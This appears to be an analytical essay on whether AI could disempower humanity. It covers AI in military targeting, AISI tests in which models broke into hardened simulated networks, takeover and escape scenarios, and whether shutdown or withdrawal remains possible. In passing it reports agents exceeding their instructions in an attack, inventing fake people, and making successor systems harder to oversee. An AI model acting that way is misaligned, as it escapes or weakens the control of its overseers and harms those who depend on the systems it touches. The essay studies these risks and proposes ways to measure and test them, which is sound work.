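On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed machines could not start up far enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to delete a file on each one in person. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The number of Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software took ten days to return to about 99% of normal.

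Amazon said its cloud outage of 20 October 2025 began when two copies of an automated program interfered with each other. The program keeps internet addresses up to date, and together the two copies erased the address of a database service in Virginia. The program could not repair the damage, so engineers restored the address by hand in under three hours. By then so many other services had failed that full recovery took more than 14 hours. The outage disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and several British banks. Amazon switched the program off worldwide until it had fixed the fault.

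These outages are about as close as anyone gets to an experiment on dependence, since nobody would deliberately cause such disruption to study it. They show that a very small piece of software can halt many everyday activities. But people restored service, and the owners easily disabled the automation that had caused the problem. Neither company gained any power over the people it had stranded. Because neither outage was a failure of AI, they show the effects of losing a digital service but very little about how much of the world already depends on AI.

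Recovery from the CrowdStrike crash depended on having enough people who knew what to do. Delta's chief executive said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. If each took 15 minutes (an invented figure), the job would take 10,000 hours of work. Two hundred technicians could finish it in 50 hours, but 50 technicians would need more than eight days of round-the-clock work. A company that lets AI run its computers and dismisses most of its technicians is therefore more dependent than before, even if the AI fails no more often than they did. Sienicki and Sienicki add that if essential institutions share the same models, they could all fail at once, when it is hardest to borrow technicians from elsewhere.

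### Where AI already operates things

Power grids mostly use AI for forecasting. Britain's grid operator uses machine learning to predict solar output, but engineers in its control room still balance the system. Google went further in its own data centres, where from 2018 it let DeepMind's cooling system apply settings directly instead of only recommending them. Local operators set limits on what the system could do and could take over at any time. In finance, models check card payments for signs of fraud in the fraction of a second before a bank approves them, which is too fast for a person to review each one.

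A worse example comes from government and involved software much simpler than today's AI. Between 2013 and 2015, the US state of Michigan let an automated system accuse people of cheating on unemployment benefits, often without human review. The state later re-examined 22,427 of these accusations and found that 93% were wrong. People lost tax refunds and wages over them. The state held the power here, since it had chosen to act on the system's output and stopped when it chose to, though anyone accused would reasonably have said that a computer had power over them.

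The most consequential case is military. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of a battlefield. It also identified the best-placed unit to strike a target and proposed how to carry out the attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), and in March the Pentagon made it a formal long-term programme.

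### Who decided at Minab

Strikes on the first day hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. US policy still requires people to select every target, as Defense One (2026) notes, so formally none of the targeting decisions were Maven's. The dispute is about how much the human selection mattered in practice.

The early accounts blamed people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and others familiar with the bombing campaign, who thought that the site had probably been on a target list built up by analysts over decades, and that the analysts had missed changes visible in satellite photographs. Even an internet search would have turned up the school, so an AI system might well have caught the error. US officials likewise told The New York Times (2026) that new technology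 was unlikely to be the cause.

Maven plays a larger part in later accounts. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it for attack, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026), relaying American reports, said some staff had expected the software to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

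One analyst had noticed the change of use in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the analyst recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder also writes that Anthropic's Claude, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The officials who spoke to The New York Times said that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings as of late November.

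These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. The mistake was in the records before Maven touched them, and a person very probably approved the strike. But that approval was a weak safeguard if the person assumed the software had checked the records, which was not its job. In that case, people kept the formal decision but lost some of the influence it was supposed to give them, which is a small, real instance of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

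It is a poor example of AI holding power over anyone, though, because commanders could have struck fewer places or hired more checkers, and Maven had no means of stopping them. If checking a target properly takes one person an hour, 125 people could check a thousand targets in an eight-hour day, and a large army can surely find that many. Many of the targets had probably been through some review years earlier, so the real number might be lower. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the school, and linked their absence to staff cuts. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

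### Breaking into a hardened network

An AI system that nobody has put in charge of infrastructure might still break into it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, with a deliberately planted way in. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model did better and also completed a test on an industrial control system called Cooling Tower.

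AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberate way in for attackers. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results.

| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
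|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't rule out occasional failures, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would produce such a run about one time in twenty. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports a median cost per success of about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, $10,000 would pay for nearly 60 attempts, so an attacker could tolerate many failures, at least if failing carried no penalty.

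In this test, Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. Real defenders who catch an attack can cut it off and look for the next one. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. AISI had switched off the safeguards that apply when the public uses these models. However, Thesis9 notes that AISI regards the result as a minimum, and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

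The test is strong evidence that AI can get through a well-built network if nobody is fighting back. It did not measure whether an AI system could stay there once somebody noticed, which matters more for power. An attacker who shuts off a town's water pumps at night does not have the town in his power if engineers turn them on again in the morning. Cooling Tower is the closest of the three to physical infrastructure, but even its published result covers only whether the attack was completed, not how long the attacker could have kept control.

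An intruder who can repeat an attack for $168 each time is a more serious problem than a single break-in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. Repeated break-ins could in principle wear down the people doing the repairs, or let an intruder alter the backups they rely on. Whether they would depends on how much the same models help defenders, which Zero Energy could not show because it had no defenders.

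### People who withhold a service

The clearest recent example of infrastructure giving someone power involves people rather than AI systems. In October 2026, Ukraine reported a restriction on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service. Terminals had stopped working on fast-moving vehicles and aircraft, which hampered Ukraine's use of interceptor drones (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). Ukraine depended on a service that someone else could limit, and it could not simply overrule them.

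It was unclear who had imposed the limits. According to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), Kyiv accused Washington, Elon Musk said the US military decides on such limits, and Donald Trump denied responsibility. Palantir quickly assured Europeans that neither it nor the US government could switch off the version of Maven that NATO uses. France and Germany had already chosen not to take part, and France had built its own system.

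No AI system is known to have done anything like this with a service people needed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 went well beyond their instructions, but they were taking a test, and no town or army relied on them. The Starshield episode suggests that once people depend on a service, whoever can withhold it gains power over them. At present, companies and governments hold that power. They would lose it to an AI system only if they could no longer make the system obey, and the owners in every case above still could.

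### What AI systems need from people

The best argument against this route is that AI systems depend on people at least as much as people depend on them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Data centres need electricity, and power stations need fuel, inspections and spare parts. Without staff, most grids would probably fail within days or weeks. An AI system that cut off a country's water, or killed the people who maintain its power lines, would soon lose its own electricity supply.

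This is a strong argument against a sudden takeover in the next few years. One reply to it describes a world where everybody has died and a single AI system of human ability survives, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It could salvage chips from empty houses, along with more solar panels, which can last 30 years. It could then build more robots from scrap and take as long as it needed to make cruder chips by slower methods. Perhaps this would work, but it assumes robots that can repair one another indefinitely and an AI system that fits on a few salvaged chips, whereas today's leading models run on large clusters. An AI system would also be taking an enormous gamble by destroying a working economy in the hope of rebuilding it from scrap.

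The other reply, that rulers have always depended on the people they rule, is harder to dismiss. A dictator who grows no food still eats well, because no single farmer gains anything by refusing to sell. An AI system with money could similarly pay technicians to maintain its servers, and they might never learn who was paying them. The technicians would have leverage only if enough of them could stop work together. Even then, the power station that supplies a data centre usually supplies the surrounding homes as well, so engineers who shut it down would also cut off power to themselves and their neighbours.

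AI's need for human labour therefore protects people from being killed or starved much better than it protects their influence. People could go on mining, building and repairing for wages while AI systems made more and more of the decisions about what to build. That would meet the definition of disempowerment even if supply chains relied on human labour as much as before.

AI systems would stop depending on people entirely only if machines could mine and refine the materials, make the chips, build and repair the power stations, and manufacture the robots that do all this. If people controlled even one essential step that machines could not take over, they could still refuse to do it. The world is a long way from that level of automation. About 4.7 million industrial robots were at work in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, compared with more than 3.5 billion working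 people. Most of these robots do one job in one place. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run production lines unattended for as long as 30 days, but with parts that other companies made and delivered.

Robots that can move around and use human tools are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy able to sustain AI without people needed 100 million of them. If shipments doubled every year and no robot ever wore out, the total would pass 100 million in 2037, or in 2032 if shipments quadrupled every year. The date would come sooner if robots worked faster than people or around the clock, and later if they broke down or were as unskilled as today's robots. Either build-up would be fast for its size, but it would still take long enough to be very obvious, and somebody would have to approve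 the new factories and mines.

AI could speed up the engineering, and a country at war might build robots as fast as it could. But even if software improved tenfold in a year, digging a mine would still take longer than that. Anyone who expects AI systems to do without people by 2028, say, has to explain how the necessary machines could be built by then.

### When operation would become power

It would be strong evidence of power if an AI system kept running a service its own way against a clear and lawful order, defeated a determined attempt by its owners to enforce the order, and made them withdraw it because they could not do without the service. Failing to follow an order is not enough, because machines do that all the time. Amazon's address program, for example, did something its designers never wanted, and they switched it off.

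An infrastructure owner can measure in advance how much it depends on an AI system. Suppose an AI system runs a town's water pumps, and the water tower holds enough for 24 hours. Staff who practise regularly can take over the pumps in six hours, so the AI system's refusal to run them would be a nuisance. After ten years without practice, staff need three days, and the same refusal would leave the town without water for two, even if the AI system had not changed. The water company could find out how long its staff would need by running a drill on a quiet weekend, with water tankers standing by.

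Owners might also give in before the system refuses a request. If a water company had once failed to make its system serve a new housing estate, it might stop planning to supply estates that the system was likely to reject. The records would show no disobedience in these cases, so an investigator would have to review the plans the company had dropped and ask the managers why they dropped them.

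## Whether people would notice and pull back in time

A manager who quietly drops every plan that the pumping system might reject has lost some influence, but nothing alerts anyone to the loss. Losses like this would matter much less if people noticed them and took the decisions back. Chin and colleagues list four things that a person, a company or a whole society must have to be in control.

Organisations must be able to set and change goals. They need a working control loop, in which they repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do, and intervene. They also need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, and their parts must work toward roughly the same goals. A thermostat fails if the heater is too weak for a blizzard, or if it reads the temperature only once a year, no matter how strong the heater is.

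Humanity has no central authority, and nobody designed a system for it to notice problems and correct them. It has sometimes acted as if it had such a system, most clearly when governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer, and they may not be able to measure a slow loss of human influence.

### Noticing a slow loss

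Companies can notice fairly quickly when AI does a job badly. Chin and colleagues describe how Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant. Klarna reported that the assistant did the work of 700 people and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. It settled routine questions in under two minutes, compared with eleven minutes for a person. Service then got much worse in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. Klarna could see the damage, had a reason to care, and could still find people who knew how to do the work.

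The public sometimes notices mistakes that an organization's own reviewers miss. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea promoted a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly written. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. The promotion caused public outrage and a boycott, and the chief executive lost his job.

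Both mistakes annoyed people straight away. Someone who loses influence to a competent AI system may get better service than before and have nothing to complain about. Researchers would then have to find the loss in statistics, which takes time. Suppose that an index of voters' influence over policy falls by b points a year and also varies at random by about σ points from one reading to the next. By a common rule of thumb, the trend stands out from chance after n yearly readings, once

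b × √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12) ≥ 2σ.

If b is 1 and σ is 5, that takes eleven readings, and by then the index has fallen ten points. Taking four readings a year would cut the wait to less than seven years. Nobody publishes such an index yet, so the count of readings would start from zero.

AI systems with aims of their own might give clearer warnings. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky expects scattered incidents in which AI systems cause trouble, none of which leads the world to stop using AI. Like rebels before a civil war, the systems would mostly avoid hopeless attacks, so the early incidents would look small. Even if AI systems openly held a base of their own, he thinks people might disagree about how dangerous it was.

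The first part of this prediction fits what has happened in the months since the Hugging Face attack, which made headlines but did not stop companies from deploying AI. The comparison with rebels is less convincing as a reason for despair, because governments stop many uprisings early. It also barely applies to gradual disempowerment, in which nobody is waiting to revolt.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to work out how informative the warning signs would be by modelling AI systems that help to build their successors. Some of the AI systems' work is "uncooperative", meaning that it makes the next systems harder to oversee and correct. In the model, cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, and monitoring catches and repairs part of the damage. With the group's central estimates, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of all AI work. The group's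 threshold for high risk is 10%, which it admits is fairly arbitrary. Halving the accident rate would bring the share just below 10%.

In this model, the misbehaviour people observe usually rises with the real amount. But every path that ends well closely resembles one that ends badly, and there is no single moment when people hand over control. Failure can also be fast. In the typical failing run, uncooperative work passes 20% roughly 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much to AI development as people do. In the fastest failing runs, this takes about five months.

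These numbers are rough, and EleutherAI notes that the model assumes all misbehaviour spreads to later systems, which is not true today. Without that assumption, the uncooperative share could stay small. The group did find support in Anthropic's published reports for one prediction, that newer tests reveal more misbehaviour in the same AI model than older tests did. The warning signs visible now therefore probably understate the problem. EleutherAI recommends running old tests on new models and new tests on old ones, so that a change in the results reflects the models and not the tests.

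Better sensing would not help if people had stopped wanting the influence they were losing. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. An AI system's effects on people's goals may likewise persist after the system is removed. However, this is one study of one network, and the public does not welcome every use of AI.

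### The argument that nobody would switch it off

If people noticed, they would still have to agree to act. MIRI's essay grants that people could physically shut down servers and power grids, but calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option because it leaves out the politics. The essay imagines researchers discovering a threat to humanity that would vanish if everyone turned off the internet for three days. It argues that the shutdown would fail because an organised opposition would form, since no authority is trusted by both left and right, let alone by the leaders of America, Europe, Russia and China.

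Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic capacity, which is what it can do, from its effective capacity, which is what it will do. A powerful heater has the intrinsic capacity to warm a house in a blizzard, but it lacks the effective capacity if its owner has set it never to run at full power. MIRI claims that humanity has plenty of intrinsic capacity to stop AI but very little effective capacity.

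The essay's real example is from 1931, when the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics objected to the danger and the lost production, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Hoover explained in a public statement that hospitals, water supplies, lifts and fire protection all needed current, so even a brief interruption would kill somebody somewhere. His statement supports the main point by showing how dependent Americans already were on electricity, but they had little reason to accept any deaths for a tribute.

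The essay also uses two blackouts to show the harm a shutdown would do, but some of its details need correcting. The blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The essay's figures of 29 hours and up to 90 deaths are for New York City, where the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated about 90 extra deaths. Power took days to return in other places, so the total death toll may have been higher. In Texas in February 2021, the emergency power cuts lasted about three days, not the essay's two weeks or more. The state counted 246 deaths from the winter storm. The essay's figure of 700 matches a BuzzFeed News estimate of all the extra deaths that week, many of which were from cold.

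The conclusion still holds after these corrections, because cutting off something people depend on can kill hundreds. But neither blackout was planned, and the one in Texas happened during a severe freeze. A government withdrawing an AI system could choose a week of mild weather and warn hospitals first.

The strongest part of MIRI's case is that people come to regard the benefits of each new AI system as normal. Suppose a hospital saves 100 lives a week, adopts AI and then saves 200. Removing the AI would return the hospital to a level that was once acceptable, but people would now see it as letting 100 patients a week die who could have lived. With each better system, people would lose more by going back, while the danger stays uncertain enough for respectable experts to say that one more step is safe.

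Removing the AI could lead to even more deaths than the example suggests. If the doctors had lost practice, the hospital might save only 80 people a week without AI. But it would rarely have to choose between keeping all of its AI and removing all of it. It could keep the program that reads scans and remove the one that decides whom to admit, or buy from another supplier. MIRI's argument is therefore more persuasive when applied to a total shutdown than to partial ones.

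In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools, borders and much of their own economies within weeks to slow COVID-19, at enormous cost, without a world authority and despite fierce opposition. So MIRI goes too far in calling humanity institutionally incapable of responding to such a threat. However, those governments could see hospitals filling up, and most people expected the closures to be temporary. It would be much easier to put off acting on a warning that voters might have little influence in 20 years.

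A slow loss of control also brings parts of a society into conflict. A health ministry may want less automation while the defence ministry buys more because it fears a foreign rival, and both may be doing their jobs properly. Chin and colleagues count such a conflict as a loss of control in itself if it stops the country from achieving its overall goals.

### What opposition had changed by late 2026

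*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults hold that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% think development is too slow. Eight in ten want the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control. It is harder to decide who should act, because 39% trust neither party to handle AI well. These answers show only that people are concerned, and one adult in ten even said they had used AI, or planned to, to help decide whom to vote for.

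Votes on data centres had more effect. On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures to restrict their construction were on the ballot in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the number of states at thirteen and describes ten Ohio cities and villages that all voted to restrict large data centres, several by more than 70%. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had called for a pause in construction. A network of campaign groups with money from AI investors spent millions on the elections and achieved little.

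That last result is good evidence against the idea that AI money already controls politics, but the voters' reasons are less encouraging. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) stresses utility bills and pollution. Companies could address many of these complaints by building their own clean power stations, which would not give anybody more influence over AI.

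Local opposition ended 16 data centre projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*. Local governments refused seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. Some governments now act before anyone proposes a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres in New York and a pause in Cleveland. Earlier in the year, Maine fell one House vote short of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*.

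How much this slows AI depends on the count, and trackers count cancellations in different ways. McLaren puts the investment stopped in the third quarter at $64 billion. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* puts planned US projects at about $3 trillion, with construction due to start between 2026 and 2030, so the quarter's losses are about 2% of that. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the total at more than $260 billion in a little over nine months, or almost 9%. At that rate, cancellations would reach about $1.7 trillion in five years, though developers would surely propose other projects in the meantime, some of them abroad.

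Opposition to new data centers may be making computing scarcer, which could slow delegation a little by keeping AI expensive. But refusing a new data center is easier than giving up a service already in use, and none of these restrictions on construction returns a decision from an AI system to a person.

School bans do come closer to that. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had banned the use of generative AI by students in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. If teachers enforce these rules, children will do more of their own thinking in class, though they can still use a chatbot at home. The districts could act because they had little to lose by stopping. Schools had managed without AI a few years earlier, and no rival could take over a district that stopped using it.

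National measures have changed less. In early December 2026, the AI newsletter Transformer described three major proposals in Congress, none of which was law. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September, is voluntary. Reuters reported that six companies had agreed under it to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could help people notice problems, but the commitments do not require any company to delegate less to AI.

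This is the sort of backlash Jedlička expected, and it shows that people can still say no to AI companies. So far they have mostly objected to buildings and to AI in classrooms, while the use of AI in government, armies and large companies, which matters most for disempowerment, has continued to grow.

### Two technologies that societies gave up

Countries have abandoned useful and profitable technologies before, although MIRI's essay treats going backwards as unacceptable in practice. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), for example, cooled refrigerators and propelled sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which they soon tightened into a full phase-out.

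Chin and colleagues cite this as a control loop that worked for humanity as a whole. People could keep their refrigerators because chemical companies found substitutes for CFCs. A few large firms made most of the supply, and the biggest, DuPont, agreed to stop. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Instruments could detect cheating. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, traced much of the increase to eastern China, and later saw emissions fall.

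Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power is a closer match for MIRI's hospital, because it led to deaths. In 2010 the country's 17 reactors produced over a fifth of its electricity, and Angela Merkel's government had just extended their working lives. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, the government took the oldest reactors offline within days, and parliament soon voted to close the rest. The last three shut in April 2023. Coal plants ran more than they otherwise would have, and air pollution from coal kills people. Voters accepted this partly because nobody could name the victims, whereas a hospital that stopped using its AI would know which patients had died.

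Germany could act quickly because an anti-nuclear movement had been organising since the 1970s and had already won one phase-out law. The government licensed every reactor and knew where each one was. It did not need other countries to agree, and it could import electricity from them.

| What made withdrawal possible | CFCs | German nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could see the danger | Yes, with instruments | Yes, after a disaster abroad | For hacking and accidents, but not for a slow loss of influence |
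| Something else could do the job | Other chemicals | Coal, gas, renewables and imports | People and older software, while the skills last |
| A few suppliers to control | Yes | Yes | For the leading models, but not for those anyone can download |
| Refusing did not hand power to a rival | The treaty penalised outsiders | Neighbours' reactors were no threat | Not in the military, and often not in business |
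| Enough time | 13 years from warning to treaty | 12 years from decision to last closure | Unknown |

Because the AI industry is concentrated, a government could restrict most commercial use of the leading models by regulating a handful of firms. Chin and colleagues, who see this concentration as a danger because one fault could spread everywhere, cite an estimate that in late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market in which businesses pay for access to language models. Businesses could still get around such restrictions by switching to models they had already downloaded, and inspectors would find it harder to see what an office does with its software than to find a nuclear reactor.

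AI most clearly fails the condition on rivalry. A country that gave up CFCs did not have to worry about losing a war to a neighbour that kept using them. Unless governments can reach an agreement and check that others are keeping it, they will find it much easier to withdraw AI from schools or benefit offices than from their armies. They have the most control over whether substitutes exist, because they can pay people to keep practising a skill even when they hope never to need it.

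### Measuring influence and practising withdrawal

Most of today's measurements cover what AI systems do or what they earn. These would help detect a takeover or a fall in wages, but few show whether people's choices still make a difference.

| Possible measure | Does it exist? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of national income | Yes | Workers can lose leverage before they lose pay |
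| Misbehaviour by AI systems in tests | Yes | It watches the systems and not the people who rely on them |
| People who ask AI how to vote | Yes, in polls | It does not show whether the answer changed their vote |
| Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | Kulveit and colleagues proposed it, but there is no regular public count | Managers may approve decisions that they have not really considered |
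| How often a change of government changes policy | Researchers study it, but there is no regular count in relation to AI use | Each election gives only one reading |
| Time that staff need to take over from AI | Some operators could learn it from drills, but there are no general public figures | A service can practise for the test |

The last measure is the most practical because an organisation can collect it without defining influence. Chin and colleagues suggest that employers treat AI systems somewhat like staff, whom they can promote, demote or fire. An employer would give a system more responsibility in small steps, return to the previous step if results got worse, and keep a plan for working without it. An untested plan is not worth much, so somebody has to test it by running the service without AI.

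A government could test whether staff can still decide claims without AI in 40 benefit offices that use it. Each year it would choose ten offices at random, and for two weeks their staff would decide every claim themselves. The AI system would keep running in the background, but staff would see its answer only if it warned that someone was about to lose food or housing by mistake. That precaution would matter even more in a hospital, where actually turning the AI off might kill patients. Before starting, the government would publish what counted as success, such as settling at least 80% of the usual number of claims with no more errors than before.

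Choosing the offices afresh each year matters because practice improves the result. After three years, about 17 of the 40 offices (0.75³, or 42%) would probably never have taken part. Suppose that offices taking part for the first time settled 90% of their usual claims in the first year of the trial but only 60% in the fourth, while offices that had practised still settled 85%. Withdrawal would then be getting harder, but regular practice would be preventing most of the damage. If every office still settled 90% in the fourth year, MIRI's fear that withdrawal keeps getting harder would look exaggerated, at least for this service.

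The government's own behaviour would be part of the trial's result. If ministers cancelled the trial because they could not tolerate two weeks of delays, it would show that they were already unwilling to accept the disruption of stopping the system. If they finished it, published the results and then removed AI from the decisions it handled worst, it would show that the government had, at least once, found a problem with its use of AI and pulled back.

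Switching off the AI in ten offices for two weeks would still be much easier than withdrawing it nationally, because the other thirty offices could take over urgent claims. A later trial could switch it off in every office in one region at once, so that none of them could pass urgent claims to a neighbouring office.

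## Why these routes are hard to rule out

Ruling out a route means showing that it is very unlikely to end in lasting disempowerment, which is easier than proving it impossible but still hard. For example, if every benefit office in a region coped well without AI, the government would have good evidence that it could withdraw AI from benefit claims, but people might still lose their influence through the economy, the army or the advice that ministers take.

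### Routes missing from the list

The argument that humanity is safe because every known route has an obstacle assumes that the list of routes is complete. The best-known accounts of such routes are not independent, so they may all omit the same routes.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008) analyses this kind of problem using the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. A safety report can put a risk close to zero, but the argument behind the number may contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

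P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disempowerment at 0.1%. Its readers think there is a 10% chance that it missed a route, and that the risk would be 5% if it had. Their overall estimate should then be 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.6%, which is six times the report's figure. Most of that comes from the chance that the report missed a route.

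The same formula applies to arguments that the risk is high. If an argument for a 30% risk has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 2% if it is wrong, the overall risk is 16%.

### Steps that break no rule

Auditors and regulators mostly look for violations, such as a payment without an invoice. Gradual disempowerment may involve no violations. A firm uses AI to cut costs, a ministry uses it to answer letters faster, and a hospital uses it to give patients a diagnosis the same day. Each step is legal and helps whoever takes it, so no official has grounds to stop it.

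Fishing has a similar problem, because a thousand boats can empty a sea without any of them breaking the law. Some governments solved it by limiting the total catch, using biologists' estimates of how many fish were left. Nobody can yet estimate how much a society can safely delegate to AI. Takeover is easier to police because AI systems break rules when they break into computers or invent fake people, as they did in July 2026.

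### Evidence that fits both outcomes

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its simplest form,

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if things will end badly, divided by the chance of seeing it if they will end well. Suppose someone gives disempowerment a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Over the next five years, companies adopt AI, services improve and nothing terrible happens. If those five years were 90% likely given a bad outcome and 95% likely given a good one, the ratio is about 0.95. Multiplying the odds by this ratio lowers the chance of disempowerment only to about 9.5%.

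Bad news can be just as uninformative. A scandal that was 80% likely in the bad case and 70% likely in the good one would raise the probability of the bad case from 10% to about 11%.

Rising wages and well-behaved AI systems are probably weak evidence that things are going well, because some pessimistic accounts also begin with both. But people can look for evidence that differs more between the two cases. For example, a drill in which staff work without AI could be more informative than several quiet years. Suppose staff would pass 80% of the time if things were going well and 30% of the time if they were not. If the probability that things are going badly starts at 10%, a pass would lower it to 4% and a failure would raise it to 28%.

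### Tests of models, not societies

Developers usually test one model at a time. Sienicki and Sienicki object that the outcome also depends on the people who use the model, the institutions that give it authority and the incentives they face. A test result may no longer apply once somebody connects the model to more powerful tools or offers it to different users.

Researchers cannot observe the same society both with and without AI. They can compare countries that adopt it at different speeds, but countries trade with and copy one another, so none of them is a clean control group.

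### Five routes with invented numbers

Imagine five routes to disempowerment, each with four steps, and suppose that each step has a 45% chance of happening once the steps before it have happened. The chance of completing any one route is 0.45⁴, or about 4%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.45⁴)⁵ ≈ 0.19.

If the routes stand or fall together, so that whatever allows one allows them all, the total is still only 4%.

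| Assumption | Chance for one route | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Every step 45%, routes independent | 4.1% | 19% |
| Every step 45%, routes stand or fall together | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| One step in every route halved, routes independent | 2.1% | 10% |
| One route closed completely, the other four independent | 4.1% for each open route | 15% |
| Every step 35%, routes independent | 1.5% | 7% |
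| Every step 55%, routes independent | 9.2% | 38% |

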